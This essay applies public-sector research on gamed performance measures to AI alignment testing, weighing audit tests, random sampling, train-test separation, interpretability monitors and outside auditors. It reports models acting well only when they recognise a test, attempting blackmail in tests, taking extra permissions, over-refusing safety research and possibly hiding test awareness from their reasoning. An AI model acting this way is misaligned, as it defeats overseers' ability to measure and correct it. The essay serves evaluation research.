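For an AI company, an audit test would be a set of scenarios that the people who train and tune the models never see. It is difficult to keep the results free of consequences. If a bad result delays a release, staff have a reason to prepare for the test, but the company could hardly ignore a serious danger that the test revealed. A reasonable compromise is to use the audit test mainly to check the company's main metric. If the gap between the two grows from one model to the next, the company replaces the main metric. When it has to act on a particular audit finding, it retires the scenarios involved and writes new ones.

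This remedy also has a weakness when applied to models. Chicago's teachers could not influence the retest, but a model that recognizes an audit test may behave well on it even if the result carries no consequences.

### Unannounced and randomized measurement

Managers can prepare for a measurement most easily when they know exactly what it will cover and when. Bevan and Hood recommend publishing the procedure beforehand and the details afterward, while keeping some details uncertain until the measurement takes place. They compare this to speed cameras. Drivers may know where the cameras are, but not whether a particular one is on or what speed will trigger it.

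Courty and Marschke proposed a similar rule for job training, in which officials would check each trainee's employment on a random date within a fixed period. Suppose a training center can raise its trainees' employment rate by 20 percentage points for any one week. This adds 20 points to its score if it knows which week counts, but less than one point on average if officials choose one of 26 weeks at random. Helping people keep their jobs then becomes the better strategy.

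Neither proposal came with a test. Unannounced checks of English hospital trusts did find reporting errors, but this does not prove that the prospect of a visit prevents them. Bevan and Hood also cite Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered patients. A statistical check of deaths in general practices would have identified him in 1988 if anyone had run it, but they think he would have kept his murders below the threshold if he had known it.

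Randomness counters perverse learning and requires few extra resources, although a result from one random day is noisier than an average over a longer period. In AI testing, drawing scenarios at random from a large pool prevents anyone from tuning a model to a few of them, but it is of little use if the model can recognize all of them as tests. Choosing real sessions for review at random after they end is more promising, because nothing in a session can reveal whether it will be chosen.

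A random sample has to be large to catch rare behavior. If a model misbehaves in 100 of a million sessions, a review of 1% of them has a 63% chance of including at least one bad session. A review of 5% has a 99% chance but requires reading 50,000 sessions. The reviewer also has to recognize the misbehavior, which Anthropic's monitor mostly failed to do with Mythos 5.

### Somebody else's data

Independent data collection mainly remedies suppression and the kind of perverse learning in which people alter records. In England, patient surveys showed much worse emergency waits than the hospitals' own figures did. Chicago teachers cheated more when they tested their own students.

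Van Thiel and Leeuw suggest several outside sources of information, including an ombudsman, grassroots organizations and panels of clients. They also describe how easily a lack of such information can be mistaken for good news. In May 2000 a fireworks factory exploded in the Dutch city of Enschede, killing more than 20 people. Investigators found many small failures of supervision by local and national authorities and the fire department, none of which had seemed catastrophic by itself. Nobody had put them together, and the factory's license was wrongly renewed.

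People who collect data from outside the unit being judged may still tolerate gaming if they want the same result as the unit. Bevan and Hood recall that Soviet supervisors tolerated or even encouraged gaming by the enterprises they oversaw, because both were judged by the same indicators. To prevent such collusion in England, Bevan and Hood recommended that a body like the "Office of Performance Data" Robert Behn had proposed regularly audit the data.

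In an AI company, a testing team would have the same conflict if it shared a launch deadline with the team that trains the models. Customers, outside testers and people harmed by a model have less reason to want a good score. But they notice some failures much more readily than others, so their reports are uneven.

### Measures for learning

Another remedy is to keep the measure but stop tying rewards to it. Staff have less reason to distort a number that managers use to find out what went wrong, so this counters both perverse learning and suppression.

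In research on the Dutch public sector, summarized by Nyenrode Business University, Roland Speklé and Frank Verbeeten found that using measures as incentives can lead to "goal displacement", in which the targets crowd out an organization's real goals. They recommend using measures to explore whether a policy is working and what the alternatives are. The study of Danish hospitals by Moynihan and colleagues suggests the same. But organizations choose how to use their measures, and well-run ones may prefer discussion to rewards, so these findings may partly reflect good management.

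The studies of Dutch municipal departments and Wisconsin hospitals suggest that removing rewards can also remove a reason to improve. Both sets of findings may be right if incentives work best for tasks with clear results, such as issuing a passport, and less well for tasks without them, such as alignment.

In *Beyond Targets*, Hamblin and Shuker comment on a waiting-time target that New Zealand hospitals gamed, and argue that targets arise from a lack of trust in professionals and may reduce that trust further. Because their argument is about people, it applies to an AI company's staff, not its models.

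According to van Thiel and Leeuw, the Dutch finance ministry advised other ministries to penalize agencies for failing to provide information rather than for performing badly, and to let agencies explain their failures. A government could similarly penalize AI companies much more for incidents they hide than for those they report. Within a company, managers could keep alignment metrics out of both bonuses and training rewards, and investigate the causes of bad results.

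### Keeping training and testing apart

Anthropic's main protection against perverse learning follows a standard practice in machine learning. Developers train a model on one set of data, make adjustments using a second, and judge the result on a third that they have not used before. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes an equivalent for alignment problems:

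1. An outer layer of oversight looks for problems. It consists of monitoring during training, audits and monitoring of deployed models. Anthropic does not train on its results or use it to try out fixes.
2. When the outer layer reveals a problem, staff write a simple, fixed test that recreates it, and try different fixes until this test improves.
3. The training data for the fix come from a third source that resembles neither of the others.

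For example, Anthropic's recent models too often refused to help with AI safety research. Anthropic traced this to an imbalance in its safety training data, which had taught the models to refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. It corrected the imbalance without training on any requests about safety research, so if the models then refused fewer of these requests, they could not simply have memorized the right answers.

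Finding a cause in this way is slow. Anthropic took several months to develop fixes for the blackmail that some models had attempted in tests. It chose not to address whistleblowing by its models because it had not studied the causes thoroughly enough. A company under more commercial pressure might not wait.

The separation is also incomplete, as Anthropic acknowledges. Staff act on what the outer layer finds, so its results influence training indirectly. For example, a model might have 100 equally common faults, of which the audits can detect 40. If staff find and fix 30 of those 40 without putting any audit transcripts into training, the rate of misbehavior falls by 75% in the audits but by only 30% in real use. After enough rounds, the model would pass every audit and still have the 60 faults that the audits cannot detect.

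The leak matters less if each fix also removes similar faults elsewhere. Anthropic tried to encourage this when it added training tasks to stop Mythos Preview from taking extra permissions. It made these tasks different from its evaluations and from the internal work where the behavior had appeared, so it attributes any improvement in those settings to generalization. A company could measure the leak by setting aside part of the outer layer, acting on that part's findings only if they were urgent, and comparing its results with those of the rest.

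The strongest evidence for separation comes from Chen and colleagues, who removed the safeguard and found that gains on one prompt injection benchmark hardly carried over to others. A comparison of two Anthropic models provides weaker evidence. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* points out that Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5, but not Opus 4.5, on prompts resembling its honeypot tests. Both models were about equally likely to mention being tested. However, when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with being tested, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more and Opus 4.5 hardly changed.

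Removing the test-like prompts may therefore have made the scores less dependent on awareness without reducing awareness itself. But the two models differed in other ways, and the suppression of awareness was incomplete. Opus 4.5 still sometimes mentioned being tested, and Anthropic had steered only one of its layers.

### Tests built from real usage

OpenAI has built some of its tests from real usage. The usual procedure is to take a conversation, remove identifying details and the old model's last reply, and have a new model reply instead. This improves coverage. It also makes it harder for a model to do well just by recognizing a test, because a real person wrote the requests and the text contains no invented characters or fake tool results.

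Building tests from ordinary conversations should also reduce evaluation awareness, at least the part caused by an unrealistic environment, as Souly and colleagues' comparison of real and simulated coding sessions suggests. But these conversations rarely offer a chance for something like sabotage, so even a realistic test made from them may provide very little information about the most serious risks.

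Replayed conversations also require strict protection of users' privacy. They represent past tasks, so they may miss what people will ask a more capable model to do. In long sessions, the new model has to continue from earlier decisions that it might never have made. And if the company also trains on conversations from the same source, the test is no longer separate from the training.

The commentary on Opus 4.5 suggests that models reason about tests because identifying what a grader rewards helps them earn rewards in training, and that more realistic scenarios alone probably would not stop this. It favors training a model to behave the same way in openly hypothetical scenarios as in real ones. A reader replied that this might teach the model to leave signs of a test out of its written reasoning while still acting on them. Training only on the final action, not the reasoning, might avoid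 this, but the discussion includes no experiment.

### Measures of internal activity

If a model's behavior and written reasoning can both mislead, researchers can look at its internal activity. A tool that detects deception or test awareness there could expose perverse learning that doesn't show up in a transcript.

The need for such tools is growing. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team that studies models' inner workings has turned to research that could help with safety within six to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

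Anthropic already runs some monitors that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey judges them not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Experiments by Heidari and colleagues support this caution, since the internal signal they studied poorly predicted when a model would mention a test.

Because serious misbehavior is rare, even a fairly accurate monitor would raise mostly false alarms. If 100 of a million sessions were bad, a monitor that caught 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 1% of the good ones would raise about 10,000 alerts, of which only 90 would be real. It could still be useful for choosing which sessions to examine more closely, or for investigating an incident that a company already knows about, as Anthropic has done with its hacking incidents.

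Only people with access to a model's internals can make these measurements, so outsiders depend on the developer for them. The measurements could also lose validity if a company trained on them, as happened with the monitor in OpenAI's chain-of-thought experiment.

### Outside auditors

Outside audits are mainly a remedy for suppression, because auditors look for results that a company has ignored or left out. METR's reviews of Anthropic are evidence that outsiders can find faulty reasoning and missing information, although redactions and disputes over METR's access limit what readers can check.

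Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By the same date, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to set minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

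The commitments are voluntary, and they set no date by which the auditors must finish their work. The deadlines also allow companies to hire their auditors a month before the standards exist. The board meeting could be at least as valuable as the audit if directors learn of bad results they would not otherwise hear about, but the companies have promised only to aim for it.

Hiring an auditor does not guarantee a useful audit. Van Thiel and Leeuw report that public auditors tended to check procedures rather than performance, and the existence of indicators rather than their quality. They also retell an account of California schools in which head teachers could get manuals for filling in the forms about their schools' quality, so almost anybody could produce acceptable data.

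For a better audit, they suggest examining the measurement system itself. Applied to an AI company, their advice would lead an auditor to ask:

- Which kinds of behavior have no metric at all?
- Have the metrics changed over time, or have staff had years to get used to them?
- Who wrote the tests, and could that team benefit from a good result?
- What has the company left out of its reports, and why?
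- How much do staff rely on scripts and manuals when they deal with auditors?

An auditor could answer most of these questions from documents and interviews. The third has no perfect answer, because an organization that writes its own indicators can choose flattering ones, and an outsider who writes them all will miss whatever they didn't think to ask about.

### Strength of the evidence

The table ranks the remedies by how well researchers have tested them, which is not the same as how much they might help.

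| Rank | Remedy | Best evidence | Where tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Audit tests | Retests that separated real from false gains | Schools; similar checks on AI models |
| 2 | Separating tests from training | Experiment that removed the separation | AI models |
| 3 | Independent data collection | Patient surveys; cheating by teachers who tested their own students | Mostly outside AI |
| 4 | Indicator rotation | One history of a program over about 20 years | Only outside AI |
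| 5 | Measures for learning | Studies of managers and staff, with mixed results | Only outside AI |
| 6 | Tests from real usage | Comparison of real and simulated sessions | AI models |
| 7 | Measures of internal activity | Early experiments | AI models |
| 8 | Outside auditors | Individual reviews and inspections | Both |
| 9 | Randomized measurement | Arguments and analogies | Untested as a remedy for gaming |

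The evidence that the first three remedies detect lost validity is better than the evidence that they prevent it. Wiltshire's ambulance staff kept altering response times after inspectors had caught them. The evidence for separation comes mostly from small models and well-understood failures, and nobody has published a measurement of how much information leaks when staff act on an audit.

Rotation ranks fourth because the evidence for it comes from a single program, where gaming changed form but did not disappear. It might work better in AI companies, which can replace a test within weeks and rerun old models on the new one. They could also try randomized measurement cheaply by telling the team that trains a model the exact dates and scenarios of some audits but not others, then comparing the results over several releases.
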